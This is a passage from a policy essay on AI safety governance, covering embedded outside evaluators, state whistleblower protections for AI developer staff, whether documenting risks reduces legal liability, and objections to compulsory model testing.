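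Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could in principle see things that an annual auditor would miss, such as a proposed study that managers refuse or a log that nobody has opened. An evaluator who can choose tests, read refused proposals and publish without permission takes some decisions about what to study and disclose away from the company, unlike one who can only comment on finished tests under a confidentiality agreement. Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company they depend on for access, and because the commitment is voluntary, the company can end the arrangement.

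Whistleblower protection helps reveal decisions that are barely documented. California and Illinois forbid developers to punish employees who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. In California, once an employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The amended New York act has no whistleblower section.

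These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though other employees may have rights under general whistleblower laws. Suppose a safety researcher reports that managers cancelled a test. If the framework had promised the test, the report concerns a violation and the acts protect the researcher. If it had not, the researcher would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger, which may be hard to show without the test. The acts would usually not protect an employee with complaints like those of Meta's former researchers about studies of harm to users.

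Both states also require large developers to provide an internal channel for reporting safety concerns anonymously. Directors and officers must receive the reports at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. This could discourage strategic ignorance at the top of a company, because an executive who receives a written warning can't later claim that nobody raised the matter.

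### Whether a written record protects the company

Kierans and colleagues argue that developers who document their risks and safety work will lower their liability. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. The paper cites a 1932 ruling that a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached its duty of care, although tugs commonly sailed without one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. The case is especially relevant to undone science because the owner could not use ignorance of the forecast as a defence when the tug lacked the means to hear a storm warning.

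By the same reasoning, a court could use voluntary standards to decide what a reasonable AI developer would do. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that developers have a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. A company that follows such advice and keeps records can show that it took care. Kierans and colleagues also cite research on the nuclear industry, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting governance can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

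Companies also have an incentive not to study harms, because plaintiffs can use the findings against them, as the school districts did with Meta's own research. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a court would probably consider practices revealed by an audit or a subpoena, but they do not weigh this against their claim that documentation protects a company. The nuclear comparison may also be too favourable, since an operator can seldom dispute where a radioactive leak came from, whereas an AI developer can often blame a user or another company's software.

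A simple example shows when each side is right. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of having a dangerous fault, and a $2 million test would certainly find it. Fixing the fault would cost $50 million, and leaving it in place would cause people $200 million of harm. If the company never tested, the people harmed have a probability *q* of proving their case and recovering the full amount.

If the company tests and fixes what it finds, its expected cost is $2 million + 0.1 × $50 million, or $7 million. If it doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.1 × *q* × $200 million, or $20 million × *q*. Testing and fixing is cheaper only when *q* is above 35 per cent. A company that tests but doesn't fix the fault it finds is in the worst position, with an expected cost of $20 million if its own report raises the victims' chance of winning to 90 per cent.

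Documentation therefore protects a company that will act on bad news and expects courts to punish ignorance, but it is dangerous for one that doesn't intend to fix anything. For AI, *q* may often be low. Kierans and colleagues describe how hard it is, even in medicine, to tell whether a doctor's error or an AI system's malfunction harmed a patient. They take this as a reason for more documentation, which is sensible for society, but the same difficulty lets a company without records hope that nobody can prove anything.

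Legislators can change the calculation. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission abandoned in 2025, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a company had been careless if it refused. A similar presumption against companies that skip a feasible test would raise *q*. Kierans and colleagues prefer to reward companies that document their work, by capping the liability of those that pass a certification scheme. They take the idea from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what American nuclear operators pay after an accident. A cap would make companies less afraid to keep records, but it wouldn't reduce the harm, and victims or taxpayers would have to bear any loss above the cap.

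### Objections to compulsory testing

Compulsory tests can crowd out better ones. If a law had named the two flawed biology tests that OpenAI is retiring, the company would have had to keep running them. Staff may also stop thinking about a danger once they have completed the required form. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance concealed a "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". The objection is strong against a fixed list of tests, but weaker against a law that lists questions, such as whether the model helps a novice make a weapon, and requires developers to answer them by the best available method.

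Sharing results carries a security risk, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help somebody build one. The state acts allow developers to redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and exempt incident reports from public records laws. In Illinois a developer can require auditors to read files on its premises and forbid them to take copies. These precautions are reasonable, but they also allow a company to hide embarrassing results. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as security permits and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was genuine. Illinois weakened this check by letting developers redact even the audit report that the attorney general sees.

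Privacy is a more serious objection to giving outsiders access to deployment data than to letting them test models. Asking users for consent, or releasing only totals, would make the research less complete. But a privacy rule that lets the company analyse conversations to improve its product, and bars all outsiders from seeing them, protects the company as well as its users.

Compulsory testing could also ruin small developers. A $5 million trial would cost 1 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 50 per cent for one earning $10 million. The state acts deal with this by requiring frameworks, and in Illinois audits, only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold must still report incidents and publish basic information about each new model. The California Legislature conceded that smaller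 companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in future. For those companies, a shared or publicly funded test would make more sense than an exemption. There is a precedent for sharing, as chemical makers have long split the cost of testing a substance they all sell.

Large companies could also save money if one set of tests satisfied several governments. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as meeting some of the bill's requirements if the developer had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code. But any danger the code doesn't cover could then go untested in Illinois as well as in Europe.
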